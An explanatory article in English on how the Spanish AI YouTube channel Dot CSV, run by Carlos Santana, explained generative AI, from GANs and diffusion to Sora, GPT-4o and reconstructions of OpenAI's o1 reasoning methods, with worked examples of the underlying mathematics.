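# How Dot CSV has covered generative AI and frontier model releases

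## What is Dot CSV, and what was it saying about AI when the boom began?

Dot CSV is a Spanish-language YouTube channel that explains artificial intelligence (AI) to a general audience. Carlos Santana Vega, born in Las Palmas de Gran Canaria in 1992, started it in 2017. He has degrees in computer engineering and business administration from the University of Las Palmas and a master's in data science from the University of Helsinki. In October 2026, *Con la IA, la tecnología se va a volver mucho más amable* (Górriz, 2026) put the channel's following at more than 900,000. The channel's profile still carries its founding promise to explain AI "para que entiendas cómo funciona la próxima revolución industrial" (so that you understand how the next industrial revolution works).

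The name Dot CSV is a pun on .csv, a common ending for files that hold tables of data, and Santana's initials, as he explained in May 2022 to Jot Down Kids, the young readers' offshoot of the Spanish magazine *Jot Down*. He had the idea for an AI channel but dropped it, then returned to it some years later, in the summer of 2017, when he saw interest in the subject growing. In November 2026 he gave the main lecture at a University of Murcia event to more than 300 students and people from the digital industry. The university's account, *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia las claves* (2026), ranks him among the biggest popularisers of AI in Spanish. Hosts tend to flatter their speakers, but the size of his following makes the description plausible.

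The main channel carries edited explainers and belongs to SCENIO, a network of science communicators. Santana also has a second YouTube channel, NotCSV, an account on the live-streaming platform Twitch, and a Patreon page where followers can pay to support him. NotCSV came later than the other two. The description under an early explainer lists Twitch and Patreon but not NotCSV, while those under his 2024 videos on OpenAI's Sora and GPT-4o list all three. The descriptions also give some idea of how he earns money. The early one has Amazon links to his camera and lights, with a note that he takes a commission, and the GPT-4o one opens with a discount code for the web host Hostinger.

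For most of the videos, the only written versions are machine-generated English summaries from a service called Video Highlight, which appear alongside Santana's own Spanish descriptions. The summaries preserve a video's topics and general argument but not his wording or tone. They also contain errors, such as spelling the AI researcher Yann LeCun's name "Jan le Kun" in the summary of *SORA*.

### From written rules to learned patterns

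Santana uses "artificial intelligence" as an umbrella term for anything a machine does that people associate with intelligence. Talking to Górriz, he used face recognition as an example. Programmers used to work out the logic that lets a person recognise a face and write it into the program. In machine learning, a branch of AI, they supply examples and the program extracts the patterns that define a face. Deep learning is machine learning done with neural networks, which are programs made of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Deep learning set off the current boom, and Santana says people therefore called it the AI revolution, using the name of the whole field for one part of it. "Machine learning" now sounds archaic to him, as does "big data".

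His early explainer on machine learning and deep learning, outlined in Video Highlight's *¿Qué es el Machine Learning?¿Y Deep Learning?*, uses a car to explain the layers of a neural network. The first layers detect concrete things such as a screw or a wheel, and deeper layers combine them into an abstract concept such as "vehicle". This is broadly right, though an image network usually detects edges and patches of colour first, and wheels only some layers later.

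How the network improves is a matter of calculus, and Santana explained it to Jot Down Kids with a schoolchild's problem. Suppose you study mathematics for one more hour a day: by how much will your final mark go up? A derivative is the number that answers such a question, the rate at which one quantity changes as you alter another. In a neural network the quantity of interest is the error on the training examples, and the things to alter are the weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit influences the next. For each weight the training program computes the derivative of the error and then takes a small step the other way:

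new weight = old weight − (step size × derivative of the error with respect to that weight)

It repeats this over a very large number of examples, and the weights gradually move towards values that produce fewer mistakes, without anyone writing down what a face looks like.

Santana dates the revival of the method to the early 2010s and credits the researcher Fei-Fei Li. Her team assembled a huge collection of images and set up a competition to classify them, and an entry based on neural networks beat the others by a wide margin. He told the magazine that neural networks borrow from the brain roughly as aeroplane design borrows from birds, with a very different execution.

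A program that tells dogs from cats takes a picture and returns a label, while generative AI produces the picture itself, or a text, a recording or a video. A computer stores an image as a grid of pixels, each represented by numbers. Santana described the task as producing the right combination of numbers, whether for a dog, a house or the Mona Lisa. By 2022 there was more than one way to generate images like this.

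### The forger, the police and the method that replaced them

The magazine's interview came out at an awkward time to explain image generation. OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, a few weeks earlier, and ChatGPT was six months away. When the magazine asked how to program an AI that learns to paint, Santana said there were several options and chose one of the most popular, the generative adversarial network (GAN).

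A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. Santana compares one, the generator, to a thief forging banknotes, and the other, the discriminator, to a police officer trying to spot the forgeries. As the officer gets better at spotting them, the thief has to make better notes, which forces the officer to improve again. The comparison is common among teachers of the subject. A set of Spanish university slides, *Arquitecturas y aplicaciones de las redes neuronales profundas*, also uses it, and credits the method to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014.

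The contest has an exact form. For any image the discriminator D gives a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. The score of the game is

V = average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(fake image))

and the discriminator's training pushes V up while the generator's training pushes it down. If D gives real images 0.9 and fakes 0.1, V is about −0.21, which is a good day for the police. If the fakes are so convincing that D can only answer 0.5 to everything, V falls to about −1.39. In theory the game settles there, with the officer tossing a coin.

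Santana's version differs from the standard design only in that his generator learns which combinations of pixels make a painting from a pile of famous paintings. In the standard design, only the discriminator sees real paintings. The generator starts from random numbers and learns entirely from the discriminator's feedback. That feedback is richer than anything a real forger gets, because the derivatives show how each pixel would have to change to make the image look less suspicious. The simplification is forgivable in a magazine for young readers, but it hides the clever part of the idea, which is that the generator can learn without seeing a real painting.

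He finished by calling GANs "una de las herramientas más potentes jamás desarrolladas" (one of the most powerful tools ever developed) for generating images. That was fair for the years since 2014, but it was nearly out of date, because the image generators that became famous in 2022 use diffusion. *What are diffusion models?*, an IBM explainer by Bergmann and Stryker, lists DALL-E (from its second version on), Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen as diffusion models.

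A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise in an image, without an opposing network. During training, engineers add random noise to a real image, a little at a time, until nothing recognisable remains, and the network estimates the noise in the noisy versions. Because the engineers added that noise, they know the right answer and can easily measure the error. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and removes some of what the network identifies as noise, repeating this over many steps until a picture is left. In a text-to-image system, the written description steers the network's estimate at every step.

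Bergmann and Stryker credit diffusion with better performance and stability than rival methods. Diffusion is more stable than a GAN because its training target stays fixed, while each network in a GAN has a target that changes whenever the other learns something. If the network that detects fakes gets too good too early, it rejects everything the generating network produces, leaving that network little to learn from. The generating network may also find one output that always passes and keep producing it. A diffusion model is slower, though, because it needs many passes through the network where a GAN needs one.

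Santana's answer also leaves out the ability to request a particular image, which mattered more to the public than the mathematics. The system he describes learns from paintings and produces paintings without being told what to paint, whereas DALL-E 2 took requests from users. His answer isn't wrong, since he presented GANs as one option among several, and he may well have given it before the announcement. Still, a reader who knew only this interview would not have expected the new image generators.

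### Text that passes for human

He was well ahead on language. The interviewer mentioned a video in which he had predicted that the next great revolution would come in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and asked why. He answered that everyone talks, reads and communicates through language, and machines were beginning to understand and produce it. He expected machines to hold conversations and answer questions. He also expected to control software by talking to it. In his video editor, for example, he would say "corta el vídeo diez segundos" (cut the video by ten seconds) or "sube el volumen a la pista tres" (turn up the volume on track three) instead of using a mouse.

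The first of those commands will do to show how the language models of the time worked, and how their successors still mostly do. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which PUCE (2026), a course text from an Ecuadorian university, defines as manageable fragments, generally words. On that definition the command has five tokens. Actual language models often cut finer and split long words into pieces. An autoregressive model then produces text one token at a time, each predicted from the ones before it. The probability it gives the whole command is a product:

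P(corta) × P(el, given "corta") × P(vídeo, given "corta el") × …

and so on up to "segundos". Having got as far as "corta el vídeo diez", a well-trained model will rate "segundos" or "minutos" as likely and "elefantes" as hardly possible. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and goes round again with the longer text as input. The course slides *IA y Grandes Modelos de Lenguaje* describe this same loop, in which the output returns as input.

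The loop works so well because of the transformer, a design from 2017, the year Santana opened his channel. *Transformadores* (de la Torre, 2023), a survey in Spanish, introduces the design through an old gap between theory and practice. Mathematicians showed in 1989 that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like, but finding the right number of units and the right weights can be very hard. Much of deep learning has therefore been a search for arrangements of units that make good weights easier to find. The transformer uses an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes how relevant every other token is and mixes in information from each accordingly, so "diez" can draw directly on "vídeo" and "corta", however far apart they are. When the model is generating text, each token can draw on all the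 tokens before it but none after it. According to the slides, attention requires a lot of computation, because doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

A transformer is a type of network design, while "autoregressive" and "diffusion" describe ways of producing an output. A diffusion model can therefore use a transformer, as OpenAI's Sora later did.

Santana told the magazine that machines were heading towards text indistinguishable from a person's, then asked the interviewer to go back to the third question and say whether it had been obvious that an AI wrote the answer. Counting from the top, that question is the one about AI in daily life, and the answer is about a hundred words of fluent Spanish on Siri, Alexa, Netflix recommendations, medicine and farming. This was an excellent demonstration for young readers, who had presumably just read the passage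 without suspecting anything, but it is only slight evidence for his claim. Thousands of near-identical paragraphs on the subject already existed, nobody was looking for signs of a machine, and the answer contains nothing that Santana in particular would know or think. It also lists Google Now among current assistants, years after Google had moved on to Google Assistant.

He said AI's command of language had amazed him more than anything else he had seen it do, because he had not expected it so soon. From one year to the next, he said, the models had gone from getting tangled after five words to writing many paragraphs, in several languages, more eloquently than many people.

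### Narrow AI, bias and consciousness

Santana's general description of AI did not yet fully reflect that surprise. Asked about "strong" AI, he replied that the AI of the day was good at very specific tasks. A program taught to tell dogs from cats will do that well, but it can't be expected to tell dragons from dinosaurs. This is weak, or narrow, AI. A human brain, by contrast, learns over a lifetime to speak, cook and finish the day's Wordle. Strong AI would have that versatility, which he called a much-desired goal that people were working on. His early explainer makes the same distinction, with a robot that can only walk as an example of weak AI. Yet the language models he had just praised fit neither category well. A single model that writes in several languages and answers questions on almost anything is much more versatile than a dog-and-cat classifier, and he did not reconcile the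 two ideas in the interview.

He explained bias with a story about a surgeon with twenty years' experience in a hospital who operates for seven hours and saves the patient. Most people, he guessed, will have pictured a man. AI systems learn the same bias because their training data reflect the society that produced them, and their output helps to perpetuate it. His example was Google Translate, which until not long before had rendered the English "doctor" as masculine and "nurse" as feminine. His account of the problem was stronger than his proposed remedy, which was to design algorithms neutrally and objectively, free of outside influence, and to test their effects on people. A neutral algorithm will still reproduce bias that is in its training data. Google's fix, which he also described, instead required someone to decide that the translator should offer both a masculine and a feminine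 version of "the doctor".

Asked whether anyone would see a conscious AI, he answered "Yo te diría que no" (I'd say no). He thought it quite improbable, though he added that AI had often surprised him. Progress had been spectacular, but in his view none of it led towards consciousness, which is very different from intelligence. He also doubted that anyone could tell if a machine did become conscious. The early explainer already contains a related argument, that imitating intelligent behaviour does not mean a machine understands anything.

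He did expect people to form closer and closer emotional relationships with machines soon, because voice assistants had become so advanced. He named the film *Her* and the *Black Mirror* episode "Be Right Back", in which people grow attached to artificial companions, as the most believable fiction about AI.

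## How did it present image generators, ChatGPT and GPT-4?

*DALL·E* (Jang and Summers, 2022) presented OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, at an electronic art symposium in Barcelona in June 2022, about three weeks after the Jot Down Kids interview came out. DALL-E 2 could make pictures from written descriptions, and it could add or remove objects in existing pictures while accounting for shadows and reflections. *IA generativa de imágenes y los problemas de la creatividad* (2023), an article in a Colombian art journal, dates the rival generator Stable Diffusion to August 2022 and explains that people used Midjourney, another rival, by messaging it on the chat application Discord. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

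No transcript or summary of a separate Dot CSV video on any of these five systems could be found. Santana did cover the history behind them in a half-hour 2023 video, "Pasado, Presente y Futuro de la IA" (past, present and future of AI). Its subtitle describes the span as Deep Learning 1.0 to Gemini, which Google released that December, after he made the video. ChatTube's *The Evolution of AI*, a machine-made English summary of the video, mentions GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion but none of the other products. Going by that summary, the video was about how engineers train neural networks, with the famous models as examples.

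### One network, one task

Santana starts about ten years earlier, with what he calls Deep Learning 1.0, when engineers trained each network for one task on examples that people had labelled by hand. He traces the revival of neural networks to Fei-Fei Li's image competition from this period. Its training set had about 1.2 million pictures, each with a category that people had checked. A team that wanted to find tumours in X-rays needed new labels, and these cost more than labels for everyday pictures because they required people who could read X-rays.

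In transfer learning, engineers take a network that has already learned to classify everyday pictures and keep its early layers, which detect edges and textures and so are useful for almost any image. They replace the last layer and train the resulting network on a much smaller set of X-rays. In Santana's history, the need for manual labelling begins to fall with this technique.

### Where the labels went

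Deep Learning 2.0 begins with networks that can handle several tasks. Santana places the rise of pre-training between 2018 and 2020, with GPT-3 as an example. In pre-training, a network learns from a large body of general data before anyone gives it a specific task. Self-supervised learning, in which the computer makes its own exercises from unlabelled data, dominates this stage.

Take the sentence "El gato duerme en el sofá" (the cat is sleeping on the sofa). Hide everything after "El" and ask for the next word, then hide everything after "El gato", and so on. Six words give five exercises, and the sentence already contains all the answers. For each exercise the program computes

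error = −log P(correct word)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the word that really comes next. If it gave "sofá" a probability of 0.5, the error is about 0.69. If it gave 0.01, the error is about 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights with derivatives, as in any other neural network. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens in this way, far more than any team could have labelled.

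The text can be about anything, and a model can better predict the next word of a recipe, a contract or a football report if it has learned grammar, some facts and the conventions of each kind of writing. This makes one model useful for many tasks, and Stanford researchers named such models "foundation models" in 2021. According to There's AI For That's *DeepCSV*, Santana later created a version of ChatGPT to answer questions about deep learning from the content of his channel. He did not need to train a network, because users can customise ChatGPT with written instructions and, if they like, files.

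ChatTube's summary contradicts itself about the data Deep Learning 2.0 uses, describing it as unlabelled in the section starting at 4:11 and labelled in the section starting at 12:32. The earlier description is right for GPT models, which get most of their ability from unlabelled data. The later one is probably a garbled contrast with Deep Learning 3.0, which the summary describes as training without data.

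Some image generators still relied partly on labels, including Stable Diffusion. Like any diffusion model, it learns from noise that engineers add to pictures, which requires no labels. But it also has to connect pictures with words. *¿Reemplazará la IA a los artistas?* (2023), a set of slides from Seminario Mirian Andrés at the University of La Rioja, shows where this happens. A component called CLIP, which turns the user's request into numbers, has trained on pictures together with their descriptions. Given a batch of both, it learns to score the true pairs higher than the mismatched ones. CLIP's numbers then guide the network that removes noise. That network works on a compressed version of the picture, with about 16,000 numbers instead of nearly 800,000 for an image 512 pixels square, and another component then expands the result. The compression is a large part of why people could run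 Stable Diffusion on a home computer.

The descriptions came from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion pairs of pictures and text from the web. Researchers often still call this kind of training self-supervised because nobody wrote the descriptions to teach a neural network, although a caption serves much the same purpose as a label. Without captions, the model could still learn to turn noise into pictures, but nobody could ask it for "un agaporni al estilo de Pixar" (a lovebird in the style of Pixar), the seminar's example.

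ChatGPT depends on people more directly. After pre-training the model, OpenAI paid workers to write good answers and rank alternative ones, and used both to turn a program that continues text into one that replies to questions. So "unlabelled data" describes most of what Deep Learning 2.0 models learn from, but leaves out the human answers and rankings that made them convenient to use.

### Two ways to get more out of the method

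Santana proposed two sources of further progress within this stage. One was to train new models on the output of existing ones. Generative models could already produce realistic text, code, images and audio, so their output could be used to train a stronger model. That model would then produce better training material, a process ChatTube calls a virtuous cycle.

Alpaca, which a Stanford team released in March 2023, shows how the first turn of such a cycle can work. The team started with 175 tasks written by people and used an OpenAI model to produce 52,000 more examples of instructions with answers. They then trained a small language model from Meta on those examples, which made it much better at following instructions. The whole process was cheap. But because the small model was learning from a stronger one, the result doesn't show that a model can keep improving on its own output.

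One reason to doubt the virtuous cycle is that models trained on generated text can lose rare words. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of human text, and a model reproduces that frequency exactly. The chance that the word never appears in a thousand generated words is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a new model trained only on that text can't learn it, and neither can later models trained only on the new model's output. Rare facts and unusual styles can disappear in the same way. Researchers call this model collapse. Engineers can reduce it by including human data and by removing bad output before training. Bad output is easiest to remove when a computer can check it, by running code or verifying a calculation. The virtuous cycle is therefore much more likely to work for programming than for poetry, a distinction missing from ChatTube's summary.

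The other source of progress he identified was multimodality. He argued that a model that takes in several kinds of data at once would understand the world more fully and in a way closer to experience. The channel's later video on GPT-4o, as outlined by Video Highlight, gives an example from an OpenAI demonstration. One AI system generated a video of the 1889 Universal Exposition in Paris. GPT-4 then looked at selected frames and wrote a narration, and a third system, Voice Engine, read it aloud in a copy of the presenter's voice, in more than one language.

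Only the GPT-4 part of this demonstration shows a multimodal model, because GPT-4 took in pictures and produced text about them. The full demonstration used separate programs, each passing its result to the next, and information gets lost along the way. For instance, a voice program that receives only a written script has no information about what the crowd in the video looks like. Santana's argument is strongest for a single network that learns from all the data together, because it can relate what something looks like to what people write about it. Even then, "experience" is a generous word, since a model can process any number of videos of people riding bicycles without ever having to keep one upright.

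### Learning by trying

Deep Learning 3.0 is about that missing part. Here the system learns by reinforcement learning, exploring and finding new strategies by trial and error, and Santana's main example is AlphaZero. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave this program the rules of chess and Go but no human games to study. It played against itself. For each position its network produced a set of probabilities p for the possible moves and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search through possible continuations produced better move probabilities, π, and the end of the game gave the true result, z. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, the error for each position was

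error = (z − v)² − sum over moves of π × log p

If the network forecast 0.2 and then won, the first part of the error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. Training reduces it by raising the network's forecasts for similar positions. The second part pushes the network's first guess about a move towards the result of the look-ahead search.

ChatTube's phrase "without data" is therefore misleading. AlphaZero had an enormous amount of data, all of which it generated itself. This resembles the virtuous cycle that Santana had attributed to Deep Learning 2.0. AlphaZero also had a reliable way to judge its results, since the rules of chess determine who has won, however badly the program understands the game. Language models have no equally reliable test of whether an essay they write is any good.

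The video also discusses robots, which can practise in a simulation and carry the skill over to the real world. Santana describes language models serving as artificial brains for robots. A person asks for something in ordinary words, the language model plans the actions, and vision models help the robot deal with its surroundings. The stages mix again here, since the planning model comes from the second stage and the robot may have learned its movements by the methods of the third. Santana also saw uses for reinforcement learning beyond robotics, including developing new mathematical theories and solving problems nobody had solved.

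Santana presented Gemini as a possible first step into Deep Learning 3.0. This was reasonable at the time, because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was telling reporters that Gemini would combine language models with techniques from the company's Go programs. Santana expected a powerful multimodal model that could challenge OpenAI's. The Gemini that Google released in December 2023 was multimodal, trained on text, images, audio and video together. But it had learned mainly by predicting tokens, which makes it a second-stage model in Santana's terms. Reinforcement learning became central to language models only later, with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In *Una nueva era con Gemini 3*, Google put reasoning first in its description of the model.

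### What a beginner gets from the three stages

The stages overlap in time, although they are numbered like software versions that each replace the last. AlphaZero, which represents the final stage, appeared in 2017, before the first GPT model. The boundary between the first two stages is also unclear. Transfer learning, at the end of Deep Learning 1.0, means training a network on one body of data and adapting it to another task. The pre-trained language models of 2018 worked the same way, except that their first round of training needed no labels. GPT-3 marked a clearer break in 2020 because it could often take on a new task from a few examples in the user's request, with no change to its weights.

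"Deep Learning 1.0", "2.0" and "3.0" are not standard terms either. The computer scientist Frank Hutter uses "Deep Learning 2.0" to mean the automatic design of neural networks. A viewer won't find the three stages in a textbook, but will find self-supervised learning, foundation models and reinforcement learning.

Still, the scheme is good teaching because it organizes the whole history around where the training examples come from. At first people label them, then the computer makes them by hiding parts of existing data, and finally the system produces them through its own attempts. Someone who understands this can see what GPT and Stable Diffusion have in common, which is not obvious when one generates text and the other generates images.

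### Artists and jobs

This interest in how the models work was fairly unusual on Spanish-language YouTube, at least among videos for designers. Lazo Altamirano, Condori Quispe and Abarca Rojas (2024) studied 36 Spanish-language videos on AI and graphic design, all from 2022 or later and with at least 4,000 views. Of these, 24 were tutorials for a tool and only eight explained how the AI works internally. Thirteen raised the possibility that AI would replace designers, four discussed its current limitations and two discussed its lack of neutrality.

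Santana's history has the opposite balance. ChatTube's summary of it begins with AI's potential for both disruption and growth, but has nothing specific on artists, jobs or misinformation. In the May 2022 interview, however, he wanted people to pay attention "a las oportunidades, pero también a las amenazas" (to the opportunities, but also to the threats), and called for ethical frameworks that everyone in the field would accept. There's An AI For That also lists "DotCSV's views on the future of work" among his chatbot's topics, so he had presumably discussed the subject on the channel.

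The La Rioja slides would have given an illustrator in 2023 more practical help. According to Seminario Mirian Andrés, copyright does not cover styles, so anyone may imitate one, but you may not draw a Super Mario comic and sell it. In the United States, a picture made by a machine has no copyright unless its creator can prove they took an active part in making it. The slides also mention a lawsuit over Stable Diffusion, which raised the harder question of whether a company may train a model on artists' pictures without asking. They include tests for bias that request "a computer scientist", "a nurse" and "a mathematician", similar to the doctor and nurse examples Santana had used to explain bias in Google Translate.

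Santana ended the video by announcing another YouTube channel, where he would try out new AI tools and post updates more often.

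## How did it explain Sora, GPT-4o and o1?

Santana made a long analysis video about each of three systems that OpenAI announced in 2024: Sora (February), which generates video; GPT-4o (May), which handles text, sound and images; and o1 (September), which reasons before it answers. OpenAI kept much of their design secret, so Santana relied partly on the company's announcements and partly on published research that seemed to take a similar approach.

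### Sora: patches and noise

Santana explains that Sora works on video cut into patches, much as a language model works on text cut into tokens. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) outlines the steps. One network compresses the video, shrinking both the frames and the number of time steps. The program then cuts the result into "spacetime patches", small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a moment, which a transformer uses as tokens.

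OpenAI did not publish the sizes, so this example uses invented ones to illustrate why the compression matters. If the compressed video has 16 time steps, each a 64-by-64 grid, and each patch covers a 2-by-2 square of one step, there are 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 patches. As with text, doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between patches.

Sora is a diffusion model, like Stable Diffusion, but its network learns from noisy patches of video and tries to predict the clean ones:

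error = average of (predicted clean patch − real clean patch)²

Earlier diffusion models mostly used convolutional networks, which process small neighbourhoods of an image and combine them layer by layer. Santana attributes much of Sora's quality to the switch to a transformer, in which each patch of the video can use information directly from any other, including one from several seconds earlier. He also stresses that these "diffusion transformers" improve as they grow. As evidence, OpenAI showed clips made with the same prompt and starting noise at different stages of training. The clips get much better with more computing power. The comparison is fair but limited, because OpenAI chose the examples and gave no scores.

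The best part of his explanation covers editing. A diffusion model can start from something other than pure noise, so one trained network can do several jobs, which is why OpenAI could show so many different capabilities at once. If you keep the first frame and put noise everywhere else, Sora animates a still picture. If you keep the end of a clip, it continues the clip. If you add only some noise to every frame, the layout survives but the fine detail is lost, so Sora can fill in a new style.

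### Does Sora simulate the world?

The video's full title ends with OpenAI's claim about Sora, "¡Es un simulador de mundos!" (it's a world simulator!). In his description Santana calls Sora "una pieza más hacia futuras inteligencias artificiales más potentes" (one more piece towards more powerful future AIs). He argues that predicting video well requires learning something about what the video shows. He compares this with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, when models that had only learned to predict text turned out to have other skills. In Sora's case he points to reflections, moving fabric and fluids. According to Video Highlight, he also points out that some clips are consistent enough for other software to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions. That consistency is good evidence that Sora had learned about perspective, since nobody had programmed it in. It is weaker evidence about physics,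 because objects can move in impossible ways even in a scene with correct geometry.

Marcus's *No, Sora has not “learned physics”* lists levitating chairs and four-legged ants among Sora's errors, and concludes that the system predicts images without modelling physics. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* describes a clip of pirate ships fighting in a cup, in which the cup's rim leaves the frame and later rises out of the waves. Santana concedes errors of this kind, including people whose legs get mixed up as they walk and objects that vanish. OpenAI admitted that Sora did not model breaking glass accurately, and that food did not always change when eaten. Santana saw these as imperfections that more data and computing power might reduce.

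Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, had a more basic objection. In a post quoted by the headset maker VIVE, he argued that realistic video does not show that a system understands the physical world, because a video generator "merely needs to produce *one* sample to succeed". Suppose you ask for a glass falling off a table. Any believable fall will do. A robot about to push a real glass has a harder problem, since it needs to know what this particular push will do. The two tasks involve different probabilities:

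generating a video: P(video, given a description)

planning an action: P(next state, given the present state and the action)

A system can be very good at the first without anyone having tested it on the second. The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* also reports his view that generating pixels in order to plan actions is "wasteful and doomed to failure", because a scene's details are too unpredictable. His alternative, V-JEPA, came out at almost the same time as Sora. It hides part of a video and predicts an abstract description of the missing part, so it doesn't have to guess the position of every leaf on a tree.

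Santana reported LeCun's objection and answered it with an example from Minecraft. When a prompt mentioned the game, Sora produced convincing footage of someone playing it, and he took this as a sign that it had learned how that world behaves. But Sora was controlling the player as well as drawing the scenery. Nobody could press a key and check that the right thing happened, so the example does not answer the objection. Santana seems to have recognized the need for such a test, because he went on to discuss interaction and a Google model that generates playable games (the summary calls it "G", but he probably meant Genie). A model that responds to a player's choices supports his general view much better than anything OpenAI had shown with Sora.

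The dispute is partly about what "world model" means. CNIL's *Are there humans in world models* (2026), from the French data protection authority, notes that researchers still disagree on whether a world model should mainly understand the world or predict its future. Santana's example combines the two, since someone looking for a lost object has to imagine how it could have moved. The Decoder's *Well, it looks like Meta's Yann LeCun may have been right about AI again* describes a later study in which V-JEPA picked up some intuitive physics from video alone. The result supports LeCun on method, since V-JEPA does not generate pixels, but it also supports Santana's belief that a machine can learn a good deal about the world by watching. LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the Sora 2 team still presented video generation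 as a route to world simulators.

### GPT-4o: one model in place of three

The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni". Santana's main point in his video is that one network now does what used to take several. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode used one model to transcribe the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to write a reply, and a third model to read it aloud. Similarly, GPT-4 could look at pictures but needed DALL-E 3 to make them.

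According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the voice chain took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, while GPT-4o averaged 0.32 seconds. Santana credits the merger, which clearly helps because a single model can begin producing sound without waiting for a transcript or a finished text. The old figures suggest that the language model's speed also mattered a great deal, since changing only that model added 2.6 seconds. OpenAI had also made GPT-4o twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo for developers.

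The chain also lost information, as the one in the Paris demonstration did. A transcript of "muy bien" (very good) is the same whether the speaker is delighted or furious, and GPT-4 received only the transcript. It could not detect background noise or that two people were talking, and it could not laugh or sing in reply. Santana was enthusiastic about what a model that processes audio directly could do, such as judging a customer's mood from their voice or making an image from ambient noise. His evidence came from OpenAI's demonstrations. On launch day, the company released only text and image input with text output, and promised the rest for later.

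He also highlighted the model's ability to tell speakers apart by voice, which earlier systems needed special training to do. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published that August, explains that the company trained the model to refuse a different task, identifying a person from their voice. In OpenAI's tests, correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one.

### Chameleon as a stand-in

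For the inside of GPT-4o, Santana had to guess. He used Chameleon, a model that Meta described in a paper the same week, and presented it as possibly similar. Chameleon turns pictures into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model does with words. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) gives its figures: 1,024 tokens for each picture it generates, and about ten trillion tokens of mixed text and images in training. One transformer reads the whole sequence and learns

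P(next token, given all earlier tokens, whether they came from words or pictures)

A user can supply a photograph and an instruction to edit it, and the model continues the sequence with the tokens of a new picture, which another component turns into pixels. Researchers call this design "early fusion" because text and images share one representation from the start. *MoMa* (2024) argues that this makes it easier to reason across them. Santana contrasts this token-by-token method with diffusion, which Sora uses to improve all its patches together.

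The system card supports much of the guess. In it, OpenAI calls GPT-4o "an autoregressive omni model" and confirms that a single network processes all inputs and outputs. The card does not describe how GPT-4o represents images or audio, and Chameleon did not handle audio at all. Chameleon was therefore a good way to teach the principle, but its details can't be assumed to apply to GPT-4o.

Santana was also careful about video, explaining that GPT-4o would process it as a series of still frames plus sound and could recall earlier frames within its limit of 128,000 tokens. At Chameleon's rate of 1,024 tokens per image, that limit allows 125 frames, or about two minutes of video at one frame per second. GPT-4o's actual rate may differ, but the calculation shows why a film would take far more tokens than a book.

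OpenAI has since partly returned to splitting the work between models. Its *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* describes a voice model that can listen and speak at once, and that calls a separate model such as GPT‑5.5 when a question needs more thought. The voice model still works directly with sound, so the argument about lost tone holds.

### o1: time to think

In his description of the o1 video, Santana asks "¿Cómo podrían funcionar?" (how might they work?), and the tentative wording is justified. Video Highlight's *Camino a las IAs con RAZONAMIENTO SOBREHUMANO* outlines a reconstruction based on two papers, both of which he links.

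He defines reasoning as turning thinking time into better results. Noam Brown, one of o1's researchers, gives nearly the same definition in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. More time won't help you name the capital of Bhutan, but it will help with a sudoku. Earlier language models began answering both kinds of question immediately. Asking them to "think step by step" helped because they then wrote out their working, called a chain of thought, and each line became part of the input for the next.

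In the first paper, *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues trained a model to produce better reasoning. They started with GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, and a large set of questions with known answers but no explanations. They showed the model about ten worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for every question. They kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer, trained the original model on it, and used the improved model for the next round.

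On its own, this loop stalls because a model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong. For those questions, the researchers gave the model the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it, then removed the hint before training. With this method, GPT-J scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 60.0% when trained to give answers directly. GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger, scored 73.0% when trained to answer directly. On primary-school maths problems, GPT-J's score rose from 5.8% to only 10.7%.

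STaR checks only the final answer. On a question with five choices, a fifth of random guesses are right, and the loop will keep the reasoning that came before them even if it is nonsense. Santana points this out, then introduces the second paper by comparing a teacher who only marks the exam with one who goes through the working and shows where it went wrong.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built the second kind of teacher at OpenAI. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style maths problems, and a model trained on the labels learned to estimate whether each step was correct. It scores a solution by multiplying the estimates:

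score = P(step 1 is correct) × P(step 2 is correct) × …

Ten steps scored at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.60. If one of them falls to 0.10, the product drops to about 0.06, so one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer exam questions, with 100 attempts at each, the step checker solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a checker trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

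### Ten attempts and one checker

From there Santana proposes that o1 might write ten or even a hundred chains and use a checker to pick one. The user would see this as longer thinking. As an illustration, say that a single chain is right 20% of the time. The chance that ten independent chains include at least one right answer is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

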